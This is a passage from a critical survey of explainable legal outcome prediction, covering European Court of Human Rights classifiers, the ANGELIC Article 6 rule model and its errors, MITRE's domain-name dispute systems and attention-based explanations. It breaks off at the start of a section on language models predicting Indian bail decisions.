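Before counting, the program removes common words, using a standard list that includes "no" and "not". "The applicant had access to a lawyer" and "the applicant had no access to a lawyer" both become "applicant access lawyer". Brüninghaus and Ashley had warned about this problem in trade secret cases 17 years earlier.

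The program still did fairly well. Its best results came from the topics and the judgment's "circumstances of the case" section, which gives the applicant's story.

| Article | Cases | Circumstances only | Topics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (torture and inhuman treatment) | 250 | 68% | 78% | 75% |
| 6 (fair trial) | 80 | 82% | 81% | 84% |
| 8 (private and family life) | 254 | 77% | 76% | 78% |

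The average for both together is 79%, the figure that newspapers reported.

Aletras and colleagues explain the predictions by listing the topics with the largest weights. The table shows the first five of the 20 words printed for each Article 6 topic. The researchers added the labels by hand.

| Weight | First five words | Label |
|---|---|---|
| +11.70 | appeal, enforcement, damage, instance, dismissed | Enforcement of domestic judgments and reasonable time |
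| +9.15 | court, applicant, article, judgment, case | Enforcement of domestic judgments and reasonable time |
| +6.78 | party, final, respect, set, interest | Enforcement of domestic judgments and reasonable time |
| −5.71 | defendant, detention, witness, cell, counsel | Criminal limb |
| −7.01 | procedure, judge, fact, federal, justice | Criminal limb |
| −9.08 | compensation, company, property, examined, cassation | Property rights and claims by companies |

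These lists are faithful because the program uses these weights to make its predictions. The first also matches a real pattern, since the Court often finds a violation when a state fails to carry out its own courts' judgments. Aletras and colleagues give *Velskaya v. Russia* as an example. But the words in the second list could come from almost any judgment, and three of the other 15 are January, February and September. Nobody could work out the label from those words. An applicant who asked why the program predicted a violation would learn that judgments where "court" and "applicant" appear more often tend to find one.

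A list can also look sensible but mislead readers. For Article 3, one of the topics that most strongly predict "no violation" contains words such as "killing", "bullet" and "kidnapping". Aletras and colleagues explain that when a case concerns a death, the main complaint usually falls under Article 2, the right to life. The Court concentrates on that complaint and rarely examines Article 3 separately, so the case counts as a non-violation of Article 3. The topic therefore predicts "no violation" because the Court often leaves the Article 3 question open, but a bereaved family could easily take the result to mean that the Court found the treatment acceptable.

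Aletras and colleagues found that the circumstances of a case predicted its outcome better than the section called "The law", which contains the legal arguments and gave an average accuracy of only 62%. They suggest, with several caveats, that this supports the legal realists' view that judges respond more to facts than to legal reasons.

This comparison is nearly worthless because, by their own figures, the law section was missing from 360 of the 584 cases, and a classifier can't learn much from a section that is usually empty. They say the section is missing when the Court finds a case inadmissible, which counts as a non-violation. But 162 Article 3 cases lack the section and only 125 Article 3 cases are non-violations, so at least 37 violations must lack it too. The same is true of at least 12 violations under Article 6 and 19 under Article 8. Perhaps the software that divided the judgments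 into sections missed some headings.

### Facts written after the decision

An applicant who wants a forecast has an application form and some documents. Aletras and colleagues had no access to such material, so they used the account of the facts that the Court writes as part of its published judgment.

Suppose two civil cases each took six years. If the judges have decided that the first took too long, they may list each adjournment and each month in which nothing happened. If they have decided that the second took an acceptable time, they may give only the start and end dates in one sentence. A classifier could then "predict" the violation from the number of adjournments mentioned, though both cases were equally slow.

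Aletras and colleagues acknowledge that the Court may have shaped its account of the facts to fit the outcome, but give three reasons why the effect may be limited. The Court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established, it has to present them neutrally, and the parties usually agree about what happened and argue about its legal significance.

Pasquale and Cashwell are not persuaded by the study. They point out that a judge who knows the result can highlight helpful facts and omit awkward ones without stating anything false, and that a duty to appear neutral makes this selection harder to detect. They compare the study to predicting whether a judge had cereal for breakfast from a nutritional analysis of what was on the judge's plate at the time.

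The comparison is a bit unfair, since the facts of a case exist before the judgment and the classifier had to learn something about them. But Pasquale and Cashwell are right that the 79% accuracy does not measure how well the classifier forecasts judgments. The problem is worse if the topics came from entire judgments, as Pasquale and Cashwell understand the method. One topic that predicts a violation of Article 8 consists of fragments of the article itself, such as "law democratic society" and "prevention disorder crime", and the Court normally quotes the article in its legal reasoning.

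### Predicting later cases

Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling repeated the experiment with many more cases and nine articles, and left out the law section. Their average accuracy was 75%. They also tested what happens when a program learns from older cases and predicts newer ones, as it would have to in practice. Collenette and colleagues single out the results for Article 6:

| Training cases | Test cases | Accuracy |
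|---|---|---|
| All years mixed | All years mixed | 80% |
| Up to 2013 | 2014–15 | 64% |
| Up to 2013 | 2016–17 | 63% |
| Up to 2005 | 2016–17 | 59% |

These tests again used equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so the program's advantage over guessing fell from 30 points to 14, and then to nine. Fewer training cases did not cause the first drop, because the program did almost as well as before when Medvedeva and her co-authors trained it on an equally small set of cases from a random mixture of years. The training set in the last row was only about half as large, which probably explains part of the second drop.

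Collenette and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in the law. That is one likely cause, but the mixed test may also have been too easy. The Court often receives batches of nearly identical complaints against one state. If a batch is split between the training and test data, the program only has to recognise the batch. Medvedeva and colleagues found that a program given only the judges' surnames predicted the outcome correctly 65% of the time.

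*JURI SAYS*, a later paper by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a website that avoids the hindsight problem by making its predictions from "communicated cases". The Court publishes these documents early in the proceedings, often years before it decides. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, they contain summaries of the applicant's submissions. The website publishes its predictions next to the Court's decisions, so anyone can check them.

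*Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) reports that, as of July 2022, the website had an accuracy of only 59.1% since it started, although its developers had originally reported between 70% and 85%. It was right in 87.2% of cases in January 2021 and 48.9% that November.

Collenette and colleagues see this as further evidence that programs trained on old cases deteriorate as the law changes. But human rights law did not change that much in ten months, so the mix of cases the Court happened to decide each month more likely caused the swings. The low overall figure probably has several causes, including the loss of hindsight, and nobody has measured them separately. It should also be compared with a baseline. The Court finds a violation in most cases it judges on the merits, so a program that always predicted a violation might have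 done better.

### What neural classifiers mark as decisive

In 2019 Ilias Chalkidis, Ion Androutsopoulos and Nikolaos Aletras applied neural networks to the Court's judgments. Collenette and colleagues list this study among those that report correct predictions in about 70% to 85% of cases. A neural network can take account of word order and words such as "no", so it can distinguish a man who saw a lawyer from one who didn't, but its weights can't be printed as a short list.

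Researchers therefore use rationale extraction, which picks out the passages that mattered most for a prediction. A simple check is to delete such a passage and see whether the prediction changes. Another is to delete everything else and see whether the prediction stays the same.

Suppose a network gives a case a 90% chance of a violation, and the method marks a paragraph stating that the proceedings lasted nine years. The forecast falls to 55% without this paragraph and is 85% with only this paragraph. The paragraph passes both checks, and a lawyer would accept it as a reason. If the method instead marked a paragraph stating that the case began in a district court in Moscow, with the same figures, the explanation would be just as faithful, because the network relied on that paragraph. But where a case began is no reason to find a violation.

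Only lawyers can tell these two situations apart, and researchers have rarely asked them. *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques for explaining ECtHR case outcome* (2026) describes a study that asked legal experts whether "model-agnostic" methods, which work with any classifier because they don't need access to its internals, can explain predictions of a violation. The experts disagreed with the methods. Because experts are expensive, the researchers also examined whether an automated evaluation could replace them.

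The experts' disagreement could mean that the extraction method picked passages the network had not relied on, or that the method worked and revealed a network that relies on the wrong things. An applicant has no usable explanation in either case. A developer would need to know which problem it is, because a better extraction method would solve the first but only expose the second more clearly.

### A tree of questions for Article 6

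Collenette and colleagues used ANGELIC, the method behind the hand-written trade secret models, to represent the law of Article 6 as a tree with 51 nodes. The top node is the verdict on whether there was a violation. The next level has five issues, the level below that has ten abstract factors, and the bottom level has 35 questions that the user answers from the facts of the case.

Each node above the questions has an acceptance condition, a rule that determines whether to accept the node from the nodes directly below it. The condition for the verdict amounts to this:

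violation = victim AND admissible AND NOT (fair and public AND presumed innocent AND minimum rights)

The applicant must be the victim, and the case must be admissible. One failure by the state is then enough for a violation. One failure is also enough to defeat the "fair and public" condition, which requires the national court to have dealt with the case in a reasonable time, been independent and impartial, sat in public, treated the parties equally ("equality of arms") and given the applicant access to a court.

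In *Zarkov v. Serbia*, the user answers that the government caused unreasonable delays. The program therefore rejects "conducted in a reasonable time". This makes it reject "fair and public", and because the other conditions for the verdict are met, it concludes that there was a violation. It prints each of these steps as a sentence.

Because each condition depends only on the nodes directly below it, a lawyer can change one without rewriting the others. If the Court added a new requirement for impartial judges, for example, the developers would add a question and change a single condition. A classifier would need new training cases that reflect the change, and many of its old ones would be misleading.

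The explanation is in legal terms, and anyone can test its faithfulness by changing an answer and running the program again. The parties can also contest specific points in it. For example, the Serbian government could argue that the applicant had caused the delays.

The program is weaker at showing the other side's case. It lists the requirements that the state met, but gives no arguments or precedents for either side. The reasons it gives are also incomplete. In *Moser v. Austria*, the output includes the finding that there was no equality of arms, but not the reason, which was that the applicant could not comment on reports the Austrian courts had used. The developers knew this when they answered the program's question about equality of arms, but the program received only the answer.

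The full output for *Moser* has about 40 statements, and some of them make no sense. The case was about a mother who had lost custody of her baby, but the program reports that she "was told what crime" she had committed. The presumption of innocence and the minimum rights of the defence apply to people charged with a crime, but the model includes them in every case. If a judgment does not discuss a point, the developers assume that the state did nothing wrong. The irrelevant statements do not affect the verdict, but a lawyer would have to read through them to find the ones that matter.

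### Mistakes that a reader can find

One part of the tree concerns whether a case is well founded, which it has to be to count as admissible. The program asks three questions:

1. Has the case been trivially answered previously?
2. Does the applicant have evidence of the breach?
3. Is the case nonsensical?

According to the text of the 2020 paper, the program accepts the case if the answers to three yes/no questions are yes, yes and no. According to a table in the same paper, any one of these answers is enough. Of the eight possible sets of answers, the text's rule accepts only one and the table's rejects only one, so they give different results for the other six. For example, a coherent complaint with no evidence at all would fail under the text's rule but pass under the table's.

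The first question is odd under both versions because a trivial answer that the Court has already given counts in the applicant's favour. In the same table, the program also rejects applicants who are the victim, but the printed code correctly does the opposite.

In the 2023 version, Collenette and colleagues replaced the three questions with the single question "Is the case well founded?" This removes the contradiction, but it also removes the explanation, because users now have to work out the answer themselves. Their separate, more detailed model for admissibility requires evidence *and* facts that are not impossible, so they probably meant "and" in the earlier version too.

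The Court can reject an application if the applicant suffered no significant disadvantage. The output for *Moser* also contains a reversed version of this rule, in which the case is admissible because the applicant suffered no disadvantage. The 2023 paper corrects the name of this factor in its table, but its sample output still contains the old sentence.

A more serious mistake concerns public hearings. The 2023 condition is met if there was no good reason to exclude the public and the national court both heard the case and pronounced its judgment in public, or if there was a good reason and the court did neither in public. But Article 6 allows a court to exclude the public from a trial, for example to protect a child, and still requires the judgment to be pronounced publicly. If a court excluded the public for a good reason and then pronounced its judgment publicly, the model would find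 a violation.

The admissibility model contains an outdated rule. It tests whether the applicant applied within six months of the final domestic decision, but the limit has been four months since February 2022. Someone who applied after five months could therefore pass this step and still have the Court reject the application. The six-month limit appears in three questions. Correcting them is simple, but somebody has to notice that the law has changed and find all three.

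A reader can find all of these mistakes by studying the published tables carefully. Finding a comparable mistake in a word-counting classifier would take a carefully designed experiment, like the ones Steging and colleagues ran on the welfare benefit. But a table is only useful for this if it matches the program. For the victim rule it did not, and for the public hearing rule a reader can't tell whether the mistake is in the program or only in its description.

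### Ten cases, then forty

In 2020 Collenette and colleagues tested the program on ten cases, nine of them from the collection Aletras and colleagues had used, and it got all ten right. They concluded that it seemed more accurate than the classifier, but they wanted a larger test to confirm this.

Ten test cases are too few to establish the program's accuracy. A program that is right 84% of the time, like the classifier on Article 6, would get all ten right about one time in six. The developers also chose each case to test a particular part of the program, which is a good way to find programming errors but a poor way to estimate accuracy. They answered all the program's questions themselves, after reading the judgments.

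For the 2023 evaluation they added 30 cases from the same collection, half of them violations. The program got 29 right, and they report an accuracy of 97% over all 40. One case, *Khanustaranov v. Russia*, is in both sets, so the program was tested on 39 different cases and got 38 right.

The one error was in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*. The developers traced it to a single answer, labelled f10, which they had entered by mistake. Finding the cause this quickly is an advantage of the method. The published wording may have contributed to the mistake, because the question for f10 is whether the government caused any unreasonable delays, but the program treats a "yes" as meaning that it did *not*.

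The accuracy figure is much less impressive than it seems, because the questions include legal ones that the Court itself has to decide, such as "Was the case conducted in a reasonable time?", "Was there equality of arms?" and "Was the victim presumed innocent?" A person who reads in a judgment that the proceedings were unreasonably long, and enters this as an answer, has supplied the program with the result. The program then only has to combine the answers, which is easy because any single failure is a violation.

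This is clearest in the 15 new cases without a violation. The program defaults to no violation unless an answer indicates one. Collenette and colleagues took the answers for these cases from judgments in which the Court had found no violation, and they report that none of the answers indicated one.

One of the 15 is *Jussila v. Finland*. The Finnish courts had refused a man an oral hearing in a dispute over a tax penalty, and the European Court held that he didn't need one. Under the published rule, a case that was not conducted publicly passes only if there was a reason to exclude the public and the judgment was not pronounced publicly either. The program predicted the outcome correctly, most likely because the developers recorded the case as conducted publicly on the grounds that the European Court had found no fault with the procedure. A lawyer asked before the judgment whether the case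 had been conducted publicly would probably have said no, and the program would then have predicted a violation.

This hindsight is stronger than the kind that affects the classifiers. Aletras and colleagues gave their program the Court's account of the facts, which may hint at the result, while Collenette and colleagues gave theirs the Court's conclusions on each legal point. Because the programs were given such different information, the gap between 97% and 84% does not show that rules predict better than word counts.

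Collenette and colleagues defend their 35 questions by pointing out that every program needs someone to describe the case. They argue that if the judge or a court lawyer has to write a statement of facts anyway, answering the questions is no extra burden. This is a fair point about the amount of work, but a statement of facts can record that a case lasted six years without settling whether that was reasonable, and the program needs an answer to that question.

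The tests also can't show whether the rules are right. If the program contains the mistake about public hearings, none of the 39 cases revealed it. Bench-Capon, a co-author of the Article 6 model, had met the same problem with his welfare networks, where test cases that depended on a single condition exposed it. Such cases would work here too. One would be a private hearing followed by a public judgment, with everything else in order.

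### Asking lawyers about the explanations

Few developers of outcome predictors have asked lawyers what they think of the explanations. Collenette and colleagues did for their admissibility model, which they turned into a tool that presents one question at a time. They chose admissibility because the Court rejects about 90% of applications as inadmissible, and because the rules are more formal than those on fair trials.

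The tool's explanations are much shorter than those of the Article 6 program. When an answer rules out the application, the tool prints only the steps from that question up the tree. For instance, if the applicant is neither a person nor a legal entity, the user reads that the applicant is not a valid petitioner, that the application is inadmissible, and that the tool recommends not submitting it.

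Three lawyers who work with the Convention tried the first version. All three thought it would save them time, and two found the reasons for its decisions clear or at least good enough. Most of the 14 lawyers who tried a later version thought the explanations justified the results. One wanted references to the most important cases, and another would have preferred a checklist of a page or two.

These answers are encouraging, but they come from a small group and are general impressions of the tool. The lawyers did not mark individual explanations as right or wrong, and nobody compared their decisions with and without the tool. Collenette and colleagues also do not report how accurate the admissibility tool is. They measured accuracy for the Article 6 program, which they did not ask the lawyers about.

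The tool is intended for members of the public with help from lawyers who don't specialise in human rights. Specialists may be able to spot a wrong explanation, such as one based on the old six-month limit, but the intended users probably can't, and none of them took part.

### Letting a classifier answer the questions

The main drawback of the rule model is that a person has to answer the questions for each case. In both papers, Collenette and colleagues suggest that a machine-learning program could answer them, while the rules would still produce the verdict and the explanation. SMILE+IBP divided the work in the same way for trade secret cases.

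A classifier for this purpose needs examples of answered questions. *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, by Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, describes two studies in which people labelled the Court's cases according to a model of this kind. The labels are for training and testing programs meant to both predict outcomes and explain them. Labelling takes longer than collecting verdicts, which the Court publishes with every judgment, but it allows a program to be trained on the reasons for a violation as well as the verdict.

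The form of the Article 6 rules makes the classifier's task hard. In a case without a violation, nearly every answer has to be right, because a single wrong one can lead to a predicted violation. If a classifier answered each of 35 questions correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would answer all of them correctly in about 70% of cases (0.99³⁵). Most of the other 30% would be at risk of a wrong prediction with a clear and legally valid explanation.

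Hindsight also causes a problem in training. A classifier trained on judgments may learn to find the sentence in which the Court states its conclusion on equality of arms. A pending case has no such sentence. The applicant claims that the trial was unfair, and the government may not have replied yet. The classifier then has to answer the legal question itself, which brings back the opaque step that the rules were supposed to replace.

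A deeper tree would help, and Collenette and colleagues suggest extending the model below its current questions to help users answer them. When the Court considers whether proceedings took too long, it looks at how complex the case was, how the applicant and the authorities behaved, and what was at stake for the applicant. A program could ask for the dates of the proceedings and the length of each period in which the authorities did nothing. A classifier can find these details in an early document and show the user the sentence it relied on. An applicant who sees "inactive from March 2014 to June 2016" can check it against the file, but can't do the same with a bare answer that the time was unreasonable.

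## Domain name disputes: adding explanations to a neural network

Researchers at MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, tried two ways of explaining predictions from case text. They first trained a neural network to predict how panels decide internet domain name disputes, and highlighted the passages it weighted most heavily. When the highlighting did not seem to help readers, they labelled the panels' findings instead and predicted outcomes from the labels.

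### The disputes and the network

A company that believes someone has registered its trademark as a web address can complain to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). An independent panel, not a court, then decides whether to transfer the domain name. The company has to prove three things:

1. The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the company has rights.
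2. The holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
3. The holder registered the name and is using it in bad faith.

Branting, Yeh and colleagues described the network in 2017 in *Cognitive Assistance for Administrative Adjudication*. They ultimately wanted to help agencies with long backlogs, such as those that decide veterans' benefits, but those agencies' files are sensitive. They used WIPO domain name decisions instead because these are public and involve fairly simple facts.

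The network reads the history of the case, the factual background and the parties' contentions. It uses attention, a mechanism that decides how much each part of a text contributes to the result. Take an invented shoe company, Tarvik, that complains about the address tarvik-outlet.com. The network turns each sentence of the file into a list of numbers, gives it a score s, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

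weight of sentence i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

| Sentence | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The website sells imitation Tarvik shoes | 2 | 67% |
| The holder did not reply to the complaint | 1 | 24% |
| The holder registered the name in March 2015 | 0 | 9% |

The network multiplies each sentence's numbers by the sentence's weight, adds the results and predicts from the total. It weights the words within each sentence in the same way. To explain a prediction, a program can colour the sentences with the highest weights. In one veterans' case, a single sentence received 74% of the weight and the next received 9%. Branting and colleagues considered the most heavily weighted sentence highly relevant because it turned an issue that had seemed moot into one the board could grant.

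Attention weights have an advantage over the word lists for the European Court of Human Rights, where each word or topic had one fixed weight for all cases. Each attention weight belongs to one sentence in one case, so the same phrase can matter much more in one dispute than in another. But attention weights are never negative, so they don't show which side a sentence helped.

The network was right in 94.4% of cases. Panels had ordered a transfer about ten times as often as they had refused one, so always predicting a transfer would have been right in about 91%. The F1 for refusals was 0.64. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that the network identified only a little over half of the refusals. A support vector machine was right in 90.5% of cases in a sample with equal numbers of transfers and refusals, where guessing would score 50%. The two results are not directly comparable,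 but they give no reason to think the network predicted better than the support vector machine, which is a simpler program.

Both programs learned from published decisions, whose writers, as Branting and colleagues acknowledge, often tailor the facts to the conclusion.

### Sixty-one readers

The 2017 plan was to test whether highlighting, along with a display of similar past cases, helped people decide domain name disputes faster and more accurately. The first subjects would be non-lawyers, followed by lawyers.

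*Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (2021) reports an evaluation with 61 people in which highlighting text did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of their decisions. Kevin Ashley notes in a 2022 review of the field by Villata et al. that the participants, who included novices and experts, had trouble seeing how the highlighted text related to the issue they were deciding.

That difficulty arises because the network learned only to predict whether the panel transferred the name, so its weights are not tied to any of the three things a complainant must prove. In the Tarvik case, it might highlight the sentence saying that the holder didn't reply, because holders who don't reply usually lose. That sentence doesn't help a reader decide whether the name is confusingly similar to the trademark.

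The experiment had 61 participants, too few to rule out a modest effect of highlighting. Suppose it had compared two groups of about 30, and decision times had a standard deviation of four minutes. It would then have had about an 80% chance of detecting a three-minute reduction, but would probably have missed a one-minute reduction.

### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

The readers' difficulty concerns whether highlights are useful. Computer scientists were meanwhile arguing about whether attention weights are faithful.

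*Attention is not Explanation*, a 2019 paper by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, reports experiments in which attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of how much each word influenced the output. Jain and Wallace could also often replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. If the forecast is the same whether 67% of the attention falls on the imitation shoes or on the registration date, the highlighted sentence can hardly be the reason for it.

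Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each example, whereas a real network learns its weights together with the rest of the model. They trained entire networks to use different weights, and also checked whether the original weights were still informative when a simpler model used them. They were on some tasks, but on others a network that weighted every word equally did about as well as one with learned weights, so attention could not have explained much there. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the task and on what one means by an explanation.

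The design of MITRE's network is another reason for caution, because the network combines each sentence's numbers with information from the sentences around it before it assigns weights. A high weight on "the holder did not reply" may therefore partly reflect the sentence about imitation shoes just before it, and a program that colours only the weighted sentence would mislead the reader.

Researchers have not settled whether attention is interpretable in general, and Bhan et al. (2023) call its interpretability questionable. Deleting the highlighted sentence can test whether a particular network relied on it, but passing that test would not have helped MITRE's readers, who needed to know which issue the sentence concerned.

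### Labelling the panel's findings

MITRE's second approach is called SCALE, short for semi-supervised case annotation for legal explanations. It starts from the section of each decision where the panel explains its findings. Annotators labelled these sections in 25 of the collection's 16,024 decisions (0.16%), producing about 890 labelled passages.

A label records what kind of statement a passage makes, which issue it concerns, and often a more specific factor. It also records whether the passage supports or undermines the point. The appendix to *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* includes these factors:

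| Issue | Factor |
|---|---|
| Confusingly similar | The domain name contains the whole trademark |
| Rights or legitimate interests | The holder used the name for a genuine business before the dispute |
| Bad faith | The holder seeks commercial gain from confusion with the trademark |

A program then copies each label to similar sentences in thousands of other decisions. It represents a sentence by averaging numerical representations of its words, so sentences with similar wording get similar representations. A well-known weakness of this method is that it barely distinguishes "the holder acted in bad faith" from "the holder did not act in bad faith". The developers tried to compensate by having each copied label record whether the original passage supported or undermined the point.

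A new dispute has no findings section yet, so SCALE uses the copied labels to train a set of models that predict which labels will apply, based on the facts and contentions. Another model predicts the outcome from those labels. According to Branting, the system has a separate model for each of 46 factual features.

These features are close to CATO's factors, and the two-stage design resembles SMILE+IBP. The main difference is where the features come from. CATO's developers used their knowledge of trade secret law to decide which facts mattered, while SCALE's annotators marked what panels had written. The annotators needed language skills but no legal training, which makes the method cheaper for an agency that can't spare experts but also makes the labels less certain. When two annotators labelled the same six decisions, they chose the same factor for about 76% of the passages.

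Features can show a litigant what is missing from a complaint. In Branting's example, a complaint fails on the first requirement. The program could show that the complaint lacks a statement that the domain name contains the trademark, or that it consists of the trademark plus a disparaging word. It could also show sentences from past decisions where such a feature was present. Unlike a coloured sentence, this explanation lets Tarvik's lawyer add a missing fact or dispute a wrong label.

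Some labels explain a prediction better than others. A label for whether the domain name contains the trademark is useful because anyone can check that tarvik-outlet.com contains "Tarvik". A label for a finding of bad faith is less useful because bad faith is a legal conclusion and the hardest decision in the case, and a model that predicts it from the contentions leaves it unexplained.

Predictions based on the labels were also much less accurate than predictions based on the panels' own words. In an early test, the developers predicted outcomes from the copied labels in the findings sections. The program recognised 84% of transfers and 73% of refusals, but only 30% of its predicted refusals were correct. Since 91% of the cases ended in a transfer, its overall accuracy was about 83%, eight points lower than always predicting a transfer. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, the measure used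 for the drug-trafficking factors, was about 0.40. A support vector machine that used the words of the same sections scored 0.815 on this measure. Both programs had access to the panel's reasoning, so neither figure measures how well they could forecast a decision. The comparison suggests that much of the information that decides a case was lost when a program copied the labels from 25 decisions to 16,000.

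Ashley nevertheless calls SCALE a major improvement over highlighting, and finds it encouraging that so few labelled decisions produced useful results. In Villata et al., he also asks whether the method would work outside domain name disputes. Panels write their findings in very similar language, and many of these disputes involve the same few issues and facts, so copying labels from one decision to another is probably easier than it would be in ordinary litigation. Branting expects that litigants would understand the labels better than the highlights, but wrote in 2020 that research on legal software badly lacked studies of what people without lawyers need.

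### LIME and the risk of a false lead

Post-hoc methods avoid labelling. LIME, one of the two that Steging and colleagues tried on the welfare benefit, alters copies of a case, for instance by deleting some words, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the classifier's forecasts, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The weights in the sum serve as the explanation.

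The sum is only an approximation, and it can mislead someone who acts on it. In the Tarvik case, a classifier might forecast a 90% chance of a transfer if the file mentions imitation shoes, the failure to reply, or both, and 30% if it mentions neither. The table compares these forecasts with the best-fitting sum, which for simplicity gives all four versions of the file equal weight.

| File mentions | Classifier | Fitted sum |
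|---|---|---|
| Imitation shoes and no reply | 90% | 105% |
| Imitation shoes only | 90% | 75% |
| No reply only | 90% | 75% |
| Neither | 30% | 45% |

The sum gives each fact a weight of 30 percentage points. A holder who reads this would expect the forecast to fall by 30 points if he proved that the shoes were genuine, but the forecast would stay at 90% because the failure to reply is enough on its own. Both facts influence the classifier, so the list of facts is correct, but the holder would be wrong about what he has to rebut.

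Branting objects that misleading people in this way may raise due process problems. The objection is strongest when an official relies on the forecast. A developer looking for faults can compare the sum with the classifier's real output and discard it if the fit is poor, as the impossible 105% would suggest here. A litigant who sees only the two weights has no classifier output to compare them with.

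### Borrowing arguments from precedents

Another post-hoc method uses the kinds of argument found in HYPO and CATO. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, treat a classifier's training examples as precedents. They defend a prediction by citing a precedent with the same outcome and then arguing about how it differs from the new case. Their model uses both factors and dimensions, and they tested it on three data sets.

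Precedents sometimes determine the outcome of a new case. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from trade secret law. A plaintiff won because the defendant had obtained the secret by deception, although the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. A new case has the same facts except that the plaintiff disclosed nothing. The new plaintiff's position is at least as strong, so a court must rule for the plaintiff again to stay consistent. If the new case instead involves a bribed employee and a product that anyone could reverse-engineer, the precedents in the example allow either result.

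Liu and colleagues show that the same requirement can apply to a classifier, since it also assigns an outcome to each combination of facts. If it predicts a win for the plaintiff, it must predict the same when the plaintiff's case gets stronger and the defendant's does not. A developer could test this by adding "the plaintiff took security measures" to a case the classifier predicts the plaintiff will win. If the prediction changed to a loss, the classifier would be flawed, whatever its accuracy.

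A precedent-based argument can therefore show whether a prediction is legally defensible, but not how the classifier reached it. The method uses only the classifier's predicted outcome, so it would produce the same argument for any other classifier trained on the same cases that predicted the same outcome. Like the imagined written explanation of the 81% forecast in the deposit dispute, the argument could be legally sound but unrelated to how the classifier reached its prediction.

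The method also needs cases that somebody has already described by their features. For text such as domain name decisions, a program like SCALE would have to find the features first.

### A newer attention system

Developers have continued to use attention as an explanation. Wang (2026), in *LegalHANOpt*, uses the same general design as MITRE's first network, with an automatic search for the best training settings. The paper reports 91% accuracy on Supreme Court cases, which is hard to reconcile with its breakdown by type of decision, which gives 89% as the highest accuracy.

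Before the text reaches the network, the program removes 146 common legal words, including "petitioner" and "respondent". This creates a problem for the explanations because "the petitioner deceived the respondent" and "the respondent deceived the petitioner" become identical. The network may highlight the sentence in either case, even though its input doesn't show who deceived whom.

Wang tested the explanations by having experts mark the important sentences and comparing their choices with the attention weights. The interpretability score is

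score = (A₁H₁ + A₂H₂ + … + A_N H_N) / N

where A is a sentence's attention weight, H is 1 if an expert marked it and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of sentences. LegalHANOpt scored higher than three rival systems. But attention weights add up to 1, so the formula as printed can never give more than 1/N. A perfect explanation of a 20-sentence case scores 0.05, and an equally perfect one of a 200-sentence case scores 0.005.

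Even with a better formula, this would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, and it would not show whether the highlights help people make better decisions. MITRE's experiment tested that directly, so it is more informative than Wang's despite its disappointing result.

### Other tests with readers

Experiments on related legal tasks suggest that highlighting helps when it shows readers what they need to know. *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study by Norkute and colleagues in which people checked a machine-written summary of a legal complaint. Highlighting based on attention made them faster and increased their trust in the summary. In that task, readers want to know where the summary came from, and the highlights show them.

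Nielsen and colleagues then gave 206 students from nine American law schools three complaints to read and questions to answer about each. All the students had a machine-written summary, and half of the conditions, assigned at random, also included highlights. Every second, the program recorded which lines were on the screen. Highlighting did not significantly change the share of time students spent on each part of a complaint. In one complaint, students with highlights seemed to move through the text more uniformly.

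The researchers find it reassuring that the students did not skip the rest of the document. But the same result would appear if the students had ignored the highlights, and a record of the visible lines can't show which lines a student read. The study also did not involve predicting who would win.

*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) covers a task closer to legal judgment. Participants used a model's answer to help them decide whether a statement agreed with a confidentiality agreement. About 49% of their comments on the highlights were about finding relevant information. One participant leaned towards the model's answer because it had highlighted the relevant area, while another complained that the highlights had wasted a lot of time. Other participants saw the training examples that had most influenced the model, which are roughly equivalent to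 a list of precedents, and one reported that these had little impact.

Some lawyers have a more basic objection to any display that suggests what to skip. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) reports interviews with legal experts about a tool that shows less important words in paler grey. Several liked it because it resembled their own highlighting. One called it "totally useless" because a lawyer has to read every word, and another pointed to the difference between "must" and "may".

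Poor highlights can also do harm. *HoT* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Ramírez and colleagues in which good highlights saved readers time and effort but bad ones made their answers less accurate. In *HoT*'s own experiment, people had up to two minutes to check a language model's answer to an arithmetic or reading question, and the researchers recorded their accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers. A test of outcome predictors needs the same separation, because a reader who always agreed with MITRE's network would be right 94.4% of the time but would never catch one of its mistakes.

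## Language models that write reasons for their predictions

MITRE's readers could see which sentences the network had weighted most, but not how those sentences related to the legal issue. A large language model can generate a written explanation of that connection. Given the facts of a case, it predicts the outcome and produces a page of reasons that cites statutes and sounds like a judgment. It does not require anyone to list factors or draft rules first.

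Language models that write reasons for their predictions weaken the oldest argument for rule-based and case-based systems, that only they could explain a prediction in legal terms. A litigant would find a language model's prose much easier to read than IBP's factor codes. Whether those systems still have an advantage depends mostly on whether the model's written reasons reflect how it reached its prediction, and on whether people can contest those reasons.

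### Two Indian systems

In *IBPS*, Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025) predict whether an Indian High Court will grant bail, which lets an accused person stay out of prison before trial. They collected 150,430 bail decisions from five High Courts. Microsoft's language model Phi-4 turned each decision into a form with fields for the accused's age, health and criminal record, the statutes involved, the incident, and the arguments for and against bail.

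The researchers then trained Phi-4 on these forms to produce the outcome, the bail conditions and the court's reasons. One version also received the text of the relevant statutes during training. The table shows accuracy, F1 and BLEU, a score for the written reasons.

| Version of Phi-4 | Accuracy | F1 | BLEU |
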